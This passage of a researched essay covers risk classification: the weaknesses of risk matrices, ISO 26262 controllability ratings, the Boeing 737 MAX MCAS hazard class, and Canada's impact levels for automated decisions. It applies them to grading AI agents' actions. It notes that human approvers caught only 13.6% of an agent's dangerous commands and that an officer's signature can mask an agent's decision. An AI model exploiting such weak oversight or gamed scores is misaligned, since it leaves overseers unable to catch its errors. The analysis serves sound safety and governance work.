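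In this example, more harmful events are less probable. Cox found that a matrix can do worse than chance when probability and severity are negatively related like this, and Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through the proof, describes such relationships as common in practice. They probably are, because organisations tend to fix anything that is both frequent and disastrous.

Even without that relationship, a matrix clearly ranks few pairs of risks. If risks were spread evenly over the small matrix, only one random pair in eight would consist of a high risk and a low one. Cox estimates that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs.

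Defenders value matrices as an aid to communication. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, who tested Cox's warning on data about contaminated blood, accept that a matrix can help people discuss which risks are high and which are low. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that when Bratvold criticized matrices at an oil-industry event, practitioners replied that matrices were good for communication, and Bratvold answered that they lead to the wrong conversation.

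Cox's result also applies to two-axis schemes for agents. A grid of stakes and reversibility can separate a catastrophic, permanent action from a trivial, reversible one, but most people could do that without a grid. The difficult cases are in the middle, where numerical estimates would help more than extra bands. Even rough estimates of probability, harm and detectability would have ranked the three risks above correctly.

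### Whether the driver can avert the harm

Car-safety engineers use a different set of ratings for electronic systems. Under the international standard ISO 26262, they imagine that a system has failed and then rate three things:

| Rating | Classes |
|---|---|
| Severity | S1, light or moderate injuries; S2, severe injuries; S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries |
| Exposure | How often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, from E1 (less than once a year) to E4 (almost every drive) |
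| Controllability | C1, at least 99% of people can usually avoid the harm; C2, at least 90%; C3, fewer than 90% |

Controllability is a stricter test than detectability, because the driver or someone else at risk must notice the danger and act in time to prevent the harm. The standard's three ratings determine how much work the maker must do to prevent the failure, and none of them rates how often the system fails. Aircraft makers similarly assign hazard classes to failures partly by how they expect pilots to respond.

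The result is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D the strictest, or "QM", which requires only ordinary quality management. The standard uses a table, but adding the class numbers gives the same result. A sum of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower means QM. Suppose the steering could fail on any drive and kill someone. If fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid a crash, the ratings are S3, E4 and C3, and the level is D. If 99% could, the level falls to B.

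Adding suits these ratings better than multiplying because some of the steps stand for large multiples. For example, the share of people who can't avert the harm falls from 10% at the limit for C2 to 1% at the limit for C1. Under the standard, a tenfold drop in that share therefore counts as much as a drop of one class in severity.

That credit is valuable to the maker. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, explain that the standard's 2011 edition strongly recommends a test comparing the software with its design model at levels C and D, and less strongly at lower levels. The test adds considerable cost. They also criticise the standard for not explaining how to establish that 90% or 99% of drivers could cope. The current edition of the relevant part, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), is due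 for revision.

The people approving commands in Anthropic's trial stopped 13.6% of the dangerous ones, which would fall well within the worst class under these thresholds.

### Whether written rules improve agreement

Khastgir and colleagues tested whether detailed rules would make safety experts' ratings more consistent. Twelve specialists from Europe and North America, in three groups of four, rated a driverless passenger pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. The pod had an emergency stop button but no steering wheel or pedals. The groups considered two events: the pod driving into a pedestrian or cyclist, and the pod braking unexpectedly.

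The groups worked in four 25-minute rounds. They used only the standard's table in the first two and received written rules for the last two. The severity rules used the speeds involved and the type of obstacle, and the controllability rules used braking strength, distance, speed and time to collision. The researchers swapped members between groups after the first and third rounds.

| Round | Written rules | Pod hits a person | Pod brakes unexpectedly |
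|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B and C | QM, A and B |
| 2 | No | QM, C and C | QM, A and A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels | Three different levels |
| 4 | Yes | Up to two levels apart | A, A and A |

The groups had the same members in rounds 2 and 3, so those rounds provide the cleanest comparison. For the braking event, the rules reduced agreement. For the collision, they narrowed the range from three levels to two, but all three groups still gave different answers. In the last round, the groups reached the same final level for the braking event, though they still disagreed about its severity. This result is encouraging, but the experts had discussed the event four times by then, and no comparison group continued without rules.

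Controllability ratings varied more for both events once the experts had rules. The researchers had shortened the rules for the workshop, leaving out details such as whether a collision was head-on, and the experts filled the gaps with their own assumptions. The researchers provided no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose E4, but those ratings also varied widely. Two of the three groups still felt the rules made the process more objective.

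Agreement among the experts wouldn't have shown that their ratings were right, because the researchers had told them not to question the rules. Some of the rules look odd. In eight of the twelve combinations of braking strength, distance and time to collision, they rated a pod travelling at 11–16 km/h as easier to control than a slower one. Experts who followed the rules perfectly would have agreed on these ratings, which might be worth checking against real braking tests.

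Chomicz, Müller-Lerwe and colleagues, from Ford and RWTH Aachen University, propose restricting the language engineers use to justify each rating. This could help reviewers find the assumption behind a disagreement. Someone rating an AI agent's action might have to complete a sentence such as "the bookkeeper would notice this within a week because…", and a colleague could then test the reason given.

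### Lowering scores to avoid action

Thresholds give teams a reason to choose lower scores. Suppose a company requires action on any total of 100 or more, and a failure scores 7 × 4 × 4, or 112. Lowering the detection score from 4 to 3 reduces the total to 84, so the team no longer has to act. Detection is probably the easiest score to lower, because errors that nobody notices leave no record to contradict it.

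Accendo Reliability, a site for reliability engineers, warns that management pressure can lead teams or suppliers to adjust scores until the total falls below the threshold. Khastgir and colleagues describe a similar pressure in car safety, where makers favour lower levels because they are cheaper to meet. Shebl and colleagues worry that hospital teams may focus on reducing the numbers instead of protecting patients. Accendo suggests that if a company uses thresholds at all, crossing one should trigger closer review, not compulsory action.

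None of these warnings identifies a team or company that deliberately changed its scores, so they show a motive for doing so but not how often it happens. Deliberate changes would also be hard to prove. Shebl's two teams had no threshold to avoid, yet one scored three failures at 168 or above and the other scored 34 failures that high. A supplier could choose scores anywhere between those two teams' and defend them as honest judgement.

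A company could look for an unusual number of totals just below its threshold, and compare them with totals from a team that doesn't know the threshold. It could also require evidence for any low detection score, such as the results of a test with planted errors, so that a team couldn't use a low score to avoid work without running the test first.

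## The Boeing 737 MAX and the assumption that pilots would notice

Aircraft makers also classify faults partly on the assumption that people will notice and correct them. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had put that malfunction in the second-lowest of four hazard classes because it expected pilots to recognise it and respond within seconds.

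### What a hazard class decides

Early in a design, the manufacturer considers what would happen if each function failed and classifies the effect. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian authorities' final report on the Lion Air crash, defines the classes roughly as follows. The limits are the ones manufacturers commonly use.

| Class | Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable chance per flight hour |
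|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or significantly more work | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or a crew too busy or distressed to perform reliably | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | The aircraft can't continue to fly and land safely | 1 in a billion |

The class also determines how thoroughly the maker must analyse the failure, and no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. A sensor that gives a dangerously wrong reading once in 100,000 flight hours is barely acceptable if the effect is major. If the effect is hazardous, the maker needs either a sensor 100 times as reliable or a second sensor and software that acts only when the two agree.

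### How Boeing classified MCAS

The MAX's larger engines tended to push its nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS operated only in manual flight with the flaps retracted and relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

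Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. To stop it completely, they had to use two cutout switches, which also disconnected their own electric control of the stabiliser.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, examined the safety assessment. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing classified unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major, even if the stabiliser moved as far as MCAS could command. Boeing gave three reasons:

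- Pilots would readily notice the moving trim wheel beside them, the change in flight path or the heavier controls.
- They could return to level flight with the control column alone or by adjusting the stabiliser.
- If the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the existing procedure, which includes the cutout switches.

The "major" rating therefore described the harm that would remain if pilots responded correctly. Anyone who saw only the rating would not know how much it depended on the pilots' response.

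Boeing classed the malfunction as hazardous in a less common range of flight conditions, which limited it to once in 10 million hours. Boeing counted a 1-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in those conditions, so the malfunction could occur once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit. A team of specialists from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine other aviation authorities questioned this in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The team thought the 1-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for calculating reliability.

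### Four seconds to respond

Boeing assumed that a pilot would take one second to recognise the malfunction and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move just over one degree in that time, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome easily.

The four seconds came from FAA guidance on how long test pilots should wait before correcting a fault they know is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting these times for airline pilots. The three-second figure goes back decades, to when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so they could adopt the standard figure without evidence. A NASA study of airline pilots had found much longer response times, even for events they expected.

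Boeing also had its own contrary evidence. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to unintended MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic", according to the *Final Committee Report* that the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published in 2020. Boeing's hazard documents stated that a reaction time of more than ten seconds could be catastrophic. A few seconds' delay could therefore move the same malfunction up two severity classes.

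The test pilot's slow response was a strong reason to test more people, because a test pilot in a simulator should have had an advantage over a crew on an ordinary flight. But one response isn't enough to establish how often airline pilots would be late.

A rough calculation suggests how reliably pilots would have had to respond. Suppose a sensor fault triggers MCAS once in 100,000 flight hours, and the aircraft crashes whenever the crew responds too late. To keep such crashes to one in a billion hours, no more than one crew in 10,000 could be late. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 trials with no late responses. The NTSB examined three flights on which a faulty reading triggered MCAS, and two of them crashed. If MCAS required agreement between two independent sensors with the same fault rate, both would be wrong in the same hour only about once in ten billion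 hours, even without any help from the pilots.

### The alarms missing from the tests

To test how pilots would respond to unintended MCAS activation, Boeing moved the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would. Pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt heavier controls and saw the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it did not simulate a faulty sensor because it wanted to test the response to activation from any cause.

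On a real flight, however, the sensor would also trigger other warnings. All three crews had a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Each alert had its own checklist, and the crews had to work out which of several problems needed attention first. Boeing had measured detectability in a much easier setting, with simulator pilots who had only one problem to diagnose.

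The crews' responses varied widely. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use the cutout switches. The crew landed safely, but the captain didn't mention the switches or the moving stabiliser in the maintenance log. The next day's crew countered MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes without using the switches, and then lost control.

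Before the Ethiopian crash, the FAA had ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the symptoms and told pilots to use the cutout switches. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches after the second activation and apparently used them. But the nose was still pointing too far down, and with the electric control disconnected, they could correct this only by turning the trim wheel by hand. The wheel gets harder to turn as the plane speeds up and as the stabiliser moves further out of position. Flight data suggest that the crew turned the electric control back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crew had recognised the problem, but too late for the procedure to work easily.

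Boeing's engineering simulator would not have revealed this difficulty. Members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review tried it and found that it didn't reproduce the forces on the manual wheel. The assumption that pilots would notice the fault therefore included a second, unstated one, that they would be physically able to correct it. Car-safety engineers rate that ability explicitly, as controllability.

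### A stronger system in the same class

Boeing originally designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres. In March 2016, after flight tests showed poor handling near a stall, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser further. AirInsight, quoting the Lion Air report, gives the new limit as 2.5 degrees. At 0.27 degrees per second, a movement of that size takes about nine seconds, close to the nine- and ten-second movements recorded on the accident flights. A pilot who took ten seconds to respond would face the full movement, more than twice as much as a pilot who responded within four.

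Investigators differ on how far Boeing reassessed the change. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that Boeing failed to re-evaluate the system, but the NTSB reports that pilots tried the new version in a simulator and found no reason to change the class. These accounts probably refer to different work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the written safety assessment was last updated before low speeds were added. Boeing considered high speed the critical case, so it saw no need for an update.

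Two other shortcuts hid the danger. Boeing had analysed only the worst combination of sensor failures, in which one sensor is lost and the other is wrong. Because that combination was already catastrophic without MCAS, Boeing did not revisit the analysis after adding MCAS, and so missed the effect of a single wrong sensor, which is much more likely. Boeing also concluded that repeated MCAS activations were no worse than one, because it assumed pilots would fully correct each movement before the next.

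In June 2016, a Boeing engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought not, except that a pilot fighting the system could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". This was almost exactly how the aircraft later crashed, but Boeing kept assuming that pilots would fully correct each movement.

### What pilots didn't know

An early draft of the pilots' operating manual described MCAS. On 30 March 2016, hours after Boeing managers approved the more powerful version, the company asked the FAA to let it remove the references. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not determine whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

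Boeing's hazard assessment required pilots only to recognise a runaway stabiliser, not to know the name MCAS. But MCAS stopped when pilots used their switches and started again later, unlike a stabiliser that runs continuously. A crew that knew about MCAS would have had a better chance of understanding this pattern.

Most MAX cockpits also lacked a working alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The alert was supposed to be standard on every MAX, but because of a software error it worked only for airlines that had bought an optional display, so it didn't work on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and postponed the repair without promptly telling the FAA or its customers. The alert might not have prevented the crashes, since it would have been another warning in an already confusing cockpit, but it was the only one that pointed directly to the faulty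 sensor.

### Who checked the classification

US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency, including a manufacturer's own employees. Such delegation is common around the world, partly because manufacturers have expertise that regulators lack. The Boeing organisation that did this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers.

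The FAA first kept responsibility for the MCAS safety documents and later delegated it to Boeing. In effect, Boeing classified its own system, because it chose the hazard class and Boeing employees acting for the FAA could approve the work based on it. The FAA also had trouble seeing what it had delegated, because Boeing spread the description of MCAS across several documents and did not update some of them after the redesign.

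The Joint Authorities Technical Review does not object to delegation if the regulator stays involved. It believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. That judgement is counterfactual, but an outside engineer could have questioned a weakness like the single sensor.

One of Boeing's delegated employees asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and another raised concerns in 2016 about faulty sensor data and repeated activation. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the 2016 concerns never reached the FAA. It also found no evidence that any of the four delegated employees who knew about the ten-second test had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated employees who responded said they perceived undue pressure, although the survey can't show that pressure affected any decision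 on MCAS.

### Error or gaming

Investigators agree that Boeing relied on pilots to respond quickly, left the accompanying alarms out of its tests, and did not update its written safety assessment when MCAS became more powerful. They disagree more about blame. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators blamed both the design and the pilots. The NTSB did not analyse the accident pilots' actions in its recommendations. Maintenance also contributed, since a mechanic had installed a faulty refurbished sensor on the Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash.

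Any mistakes the pilots made would not justify the classification, because its purpose was to predict how ordinary crews would respond, including tired or inexperienced ones. The Lion Air pilots each had more than 4,000 hours on 737s, while the Ethiopian first officer had 207.

Boeing and the FAA have both maintained that the certification complied with regulations. Boeing told the NTSB that its assumptions came from FAA guidance and that it used them on all its models. Even the House committee accepts that Boeing had no duty to disclose the ten-second test. Boeing's engineers also didn't regard MCAS as new, because a military tanker already used a version of it. These points support the view that the low hazard class was an honest mistake that the rules allowed.

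Other evidence suggests that Boeing employees gamed the oversight process. At a 2013 meeting, employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might bring a "greater certification and training impact". In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training assessors about the expansion of MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only employee charged.

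The evidence that Boeing deliberately under-described MCAS is therefore strong, but it mainly concerns training and how much attention MCAS received. None of it shows that anyone chose the "major" class while believing it was wrong. Still, describing MCAS as a minor addition made it less likely to attract the human-factors tests that could have corrected its class. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that nobody designed any such tests for MCAS.

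### What changed afterwards

The NTSB recommended that Boeing reassess the MAX, accounting for all the alarms that could accompany a fault, and that other manufacturers do the same wherever they had assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly. It also asked the FAA to develop validated methods for testing such assumptions.

Before the MAX returned to service in the United States in late 2020, Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and to activate only once each time the angle becomes too high. These changes addressed two of the main safety issues the FAA (2022) listed, MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands. The third was how far MCAS could move the stabiliser.

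Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA may no longer delegate approval of an airliner's critical design features until it has reviewed and validated the maker's assumptions about human behaviour. Makers must disclose systems that can act without a pilot's command. The law also required the FAA to ensure that safety assessments of significant design changes account for realistic pilot response times. It was meant to stop new airliners from being certified without a modern system for prioritising alerts, but Congress later exempted two remaining MAX versions in return for other safety improvements.

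In August 2024 the FAA issued a new rule on system safety assessments, based on proposals an advisory group made more than 20 years earlier. Among other things, it requires manufacturers to eliminate significant hidden failures where practical, or else limit how long they can go unnoticed. These reforms make the assumptions harder to overlook, but "realistic" response times will improve a classification only if someone measures them under realistic conditions.

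### Giving credit for detection

The owner of the office agent could make Boeing's mistake by assuming that the bookkeeper would always notice a wrong ledger rule. That assumption would lower the calculated expected loss from $91 to $10, although nothing about the action had changed. A $5 review that catches half of errors would then appear to save only $5, so the owner would see no financial reason to require it.

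A test with planted errors could justify the lower tier, but only if it took place on a normal working day, with the bookkeeper's usual alerts and interruptions and no warning of what to look for. It should also continue until the bookkeeper has corrected the accounts, because people can recognise a fault too late to correct it, as the Ethiopian crew did.

The lower tier should apply only to the version of the agent that the owner tested. If the owner later lets the agent change every customer's account instead of one, the bookkeeper may be just as likely to notice an error, but the error could do far more harm before anyone corrects it.

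## Canada's impact levels for automated government decisions

Canada's federal departments classify their own automated systems, as Boeing did with its software. Boeing judged how pilots would respond to a fault, whereas the departments use a questionnaire that gives each answer a fixed number of points. The total determines which of four impact levels the system falls into. The software may decide alone at the bottom two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the top two.

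### The levels and what they require

Canada's rules for automated government decisions are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019. The Treasury Board is a cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, and the Secretariat is the department that supports it. Before using an automated decision system, a department must complete and publish a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment.

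The directive covers decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as visas and benefit claims. It applies to any technology that assists or replaces human judgement, whether or not it uses AI. A department therefore still needs an assessment when an official signs the decision.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
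| Typical effects | Reversible and brief | Likely reversible and short-term | Hard to reverse and ongoing | Irreversible and perpetual |
| Final decision | Software may decide | Software may decide | A person decides | A person decides |
| Expert reviewers | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Same as III |
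| Explanation | General, published | Individual, for each refusal | Same as II | Same as II |
| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's top official | Treasury Board |

These are the duties in the April 2023 version. From Level II up, departments must also analyse how the system affects people of different genders and backgrounds. Levels III and IV require a plan for outages and specific points where people can intervene before the final decision.

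The directive doesn't require departments to measure how many wrong recommendations the human decision-maker would catch. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, policy staff who reviewed the directive, warn in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* that people tend to see automated outputs as objective, which may undermine their oversight.

AI agents make the requirement harder to apply. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an institution using agents needs a way to apply the directive's conditions to the agents' work. If an agent chose the evidence and drafted a refusal, an officer's signature might satisfy the requirement's wording even though the agent had decided most of the case.

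### How the questionnaire sets the level

The current version, described in Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Total** | **65** | **169** |

A system's share of the 169 points determines its impact level. Level I covers scores up to 25%, Level II 26% to 50%, Level III 51% to 75%, and Level IV 76% and above.

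The directive describes the levels mainly by how reversible and lasting the effects are, but those are only two of the topics in the impact area. Questions about data, such as whether the system uses personal information, count slightly more than the whole impact area. A system with the maximum 52 points for impact and none elsewhere would score 31%, which is Level II, even if its effects were irreversible and perpetual. Real systems would score points in other areas too, but a system with no points for data could never reach Level IV, however much harm it did.

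Adding points is useful because everyone answers the same questions and an outsider can see which answers produced the level. But a low score in one area can offset a dangerous answer in another, much as a good detection score could offset a lethal failure when engineers multiplied their ratings. A department could prevent this by setting a minimum level for any decision with severe, irreversible effects.

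Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the fewest points. This makes sense for questions about safeguards, because nobody should get credit for a safeguard they can't confirm. But for questions about risk, it rewards ignorance, because a team that hasn't found out whether a decision is reversible gets a lower risk score than one that knows it is irreversible. Srivastava's scheme for agents instead requires an unsure rater to assume the worst.

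### Credit for safeguards

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, such as consultations, audit trails and privacy protection. If a system earns at least 80% of these points, its risk score falls by 15%; otherwise, the score stays the same.

The reduction is modest, but it can change the level of a system that is near a boundary:

| Risk score | Level | After the deduction | New level | Main duties removed |
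|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | II | 24.7% | I | Expert review, notice and individual explanations |
| 58% | III | 49.3% | II | Human final decision and the top official's approval |
| 88% | IV | 74.8% | III | Second expert reviewer and Treasury Board approval |

In the version departments used in 2023, a system earned two mitigation points if staff could override it. Those points could help remove the requirement that a human make the decision.

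Most of the 2023 mitigation questions ask whether a process exists, not how well it works. An audit trail that nobody reads earns as many points as one that staff check every week. Following the international medical forum's advice to categorise software before counting risk controls would avoid this problem. If the Secretariat wants to keep the deduction, it could require evidence that the safeguards catch errors.

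### Scoring a work permit system

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, uses two tools to process work permit applications from people already in Canada. The tools sort applications by complexity and automatically confirm that routine applicants are eligible, but they can't refuse anyone. An officer still checks whether each applicant is admissible, for example on security grounds, and makes the final decision. The tools use rules written by staff, not machine learning.

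IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) gives the points for every answer:

| Subject of the answers | Points |
|---|---|
| Reasons for automating, public scrutiny and stakes | 9 |
| Type of decision, the system's role and who uses it | 13 |
| Reversibility and duration | 3 |
| Effects on rights, dignity, health, finances and the environment | 5 |
| Data | 22 |
| **Total** | **52** |

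The system scored 41% of the 126 risk points possible in an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which put it in Level II. IRCC had to arrange an expert review, analyse the effects on different groups, notify applicants, explain refusals and give staff documentation. At Level II, the software could have made decisions without an officer, but IRCC chose to keep one.

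IRCC earned 35 of the 46 mitigation points, two short of the 37 it needed for the deduction. It answered no to ten questions worth 11 points in total, including some about whether it had published documents such as its process for testing data for bias. Publishing two of these documents would probably have earned it the deduction. That would have reduced the risk score to 44 points, or 35%, which is still Level II.

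With the deduction, changing four answers could have moved the system to Level I:

- The system makes assessments that require judgement or discretion (4 points).
- The stakes of the decisions are very high (4).
- A different part of the organisation developed the system (4).
- The project is in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation (3).

If a "no" to each of these scores zero, the total falls to 37, and the deduction brings it to 31.45, just under 25%. The first two answers were open to argument. The tools apply fixed rules to routine cases, so IRCC could have said they involve no judgement. It also called the stakes very high while reporting "little to no impact" on every kind of interest listed. IRCC chose the higher-scoring answer both times, so this assessment is not evidence of gaming, but a department that wanted a lower level could have argued for one.

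Moving up to Level III would have taken at least 12 more points. No answer in the assessment scored more than four, so giving the tools the final decision would probably not have changed the level by itself. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* describes another system that records admissibility and gives final approval itself for some applications from Ukrainians. That system is also in Level II, which supports this conclusion. The questionnaire determines whether a person must make the decision, but the answer about who currently makes it has little effect on the result.

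### Whether anyone would notice an error

No question in the work permit assessment covers how likely someone is to notice a wrong result in time to correct it. The closest ones cover whether the process is hard to explain, whether users can give feedback, whether clients can challenge a decision and whether staff can override it. The Secretariat's summary of the current questionnaire doesn't list detectability as a risk area either.

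The omission matters for the work permit tools because their errors are wrong approvals, and applicants wrongly found eligible have no reason to complain, unlike those who are refused. IRCC reasons that the tools cause no negative impacts because they can't refuse anyone. This ignores the effects of wrong approvals, and of slower processing for people whose applications a tool wrongly treats as complex. IRCC checks whether officers reach the same positive findings as the tools, which could reveal wrong approvals if the officers don't know what the tool decided, but the results of this check don't affect the questionnaire score.

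A model used for employment insurance, which pays people who lose their jobs, has a similar problem at a lower level. It predicts which claims would stay the same if staff recalculated them, so that staff can skip those claims. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for this model gives it 30 points on a 126-point scale, which puts it in Level I, three points short of Level II.

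Officers recalculate a claim if the client asks about it. But a client who is slightly underpaid may not know that a recalculation is possible, and at Level I the department doesn't have to tell clients that it uses the model. Even at higher levels, departments must explain individual decisions only when denying something or taking regulatory action, so clients get little help noticing other kinds of error.

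### Who checks the answers

From Level II up, experts review the assessment before the system launches. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* tells them to start by checking the answers against the evidence and confirming the impact level. If they find a discrepancy that calls for a new assessment, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with it.

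This is a real check, but a system wrongly placed in the lowest level never reaches the reviewers, as with class I medical devices in Europe. The department also chooses the reviewers and can pay them, although the guide treats payment as a possible conflict of interest and recommends reviewers from outside the department.

Reviewers don't have to reproduce the system's results. When Canada's foreign ministry reviewed an IRCC model for young foreign workers, its data scientists relied on documents from IRCC, according to the Government of Canada's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*. They could spot an inconsistent answer from these documents, but would have had more trouble finding an error that IRCC had missed.

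The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* is an online form that stores a user's answers only on their own computer, where the government can't see them. A team could easily change its answers until it got the impact level it wanted, then publish only the final version. There is no evidence that any department has done this, and the privacy also lets teams plan honestly at an early stage. The Secretariat could deter abuse by keeping a log of changed answers for reviewers.

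### How many systems have an assessment

Departments were slow to publish their assessments. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites an early newspaper report that found only one, from the Treasury Board itself. By the time of the third review there were five. Bitar and colleagues attribute the low number to the pandemic and to the directive's exclusion of systems developed or procured before April 2020. They also suggest that some departments may not have known about the rules.

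Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* reports that the total had reached 22 by August 2024, with nearly half from IRCC. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a question in Parliament, lists seven IRCC assessments, all at Level II. The systems did very different jobs, including detecting fraud, sorting visa applications and approving sponsors of refugees. Each may deserve Level II, but IRCC could not use the levels to decide which of the seven needed the most oversight.

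In November 2025 the government launched a public register of its AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) counted 409 systems at 42 organisations, with 39% in production and 44% in development. About 86% were for internal use.

The gap between 22 assessments and 409 systems doesn't measure non-compliance. The counts are more than a year apart, and many of the registered systems search documents or draft text without deciding anything about a person. Three of IRCC's seven assessed systems don't use AI, so they wouldn't necessarily appear in an AI register even though they need an assessment.

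The register is also a poor way to find missing assessments. The OECD notes that the government compiled it from existing sources, including published assessments, so a system that a department never reported could be missing from both the register and the published assessments. Das and colleagues add that many entries don't mention errors or how staff should handle them. The government has committed to publishing a second version of the register by the end of 2026.

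### Late and missing assessments

IRCC began testing automated sorting of visitor visa applications from China in 2018. It published an assessment of its overseas visa system in January 2022, along with an expert review from 2018. On the system's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page, IRCC acknowledges that this review doesn't cover everything in the directive, which came later. The delay in publishing the assessment didn't necessarily breach the directive, because it didn't originally apply to older systems.

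For the same reason, IRCC has no assessment for the software that approves some electronic travel authorisations without an officer. *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on Canadian AI compliance, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply.

IRCC also says it needs no assessment for several tools that assign applications to officers, including one for study permits, because they don't make or recommend decisions. That is debatable, since the directive also covers a "related assessment about a client", and sorting an application could count as one. Departments decide for themselves whether a tool is in scope. Employers have the same freedom under New York City's law on hiring software, which has made non-compliance hard to establish there.

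The department's spreadsheet tool, Chinook, is another difficult case. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has condensed visa applications into simplified views since 2018. IRCC says that Chinook isn't AI and doesn't make decisions, but immigration lawyers worry that officers rely on the condensed version. If the summary leaves out an important document, an officer who reads only the summary can't notice the omission. In its list of tools, IRCC describes an assessment of a spreadsheet tool like this as "in progress".

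The Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action under the directive by the third review. IRCC told Parliament in 2023 that nobody had found it in breach and that it had scored perfectly for compliance in a government management review. Such a score can show that a department filed the right documents, but not that its answers were accurate or that it correctly decided which tools to leave out.

### Criticism and amendments

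The communications scholar Fenwick McKelvey criticised the questionnaire soon after its launch, arguing that its format might limit its value as an evaluation and that the score left room for interpretation. Benoit Deshaies, an official responsible for it, acknowledged in an interview with Kaye that the quality of assessments varied, but said they had improved, especially when lawyers and subject experts worked on them with technical staff. Departments don't have to consult his team.

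The assessments have been useful to outsiders. The immigration lawyer Will Tao has criticised the process, but the assessments are his main public source of information on IRCC's automated systems. In 2024 IRCC published an analysis of how one tool affected different groups. It revealed that travel history and country of origin influenced how the tool sorted applicants, a disclosure Tao welcomed as "unheard of". But IRCC keeps the work permit tools' rules secret to protect the immigration system, so applicants can't check whether a tool applied them correctly.

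Das, Ahmed and colleagues compared the visa system's assessment with applicants' discussions on Reddit and found that the assessment didn't adequately capture the harm that waiting and uncertainty can do. People who post about their visas online may be unusually worried or dissatisfied, and they often can't tell whether software caused a delay. Still, a department can easily miss this harm if it considers only what happens after a refusal.

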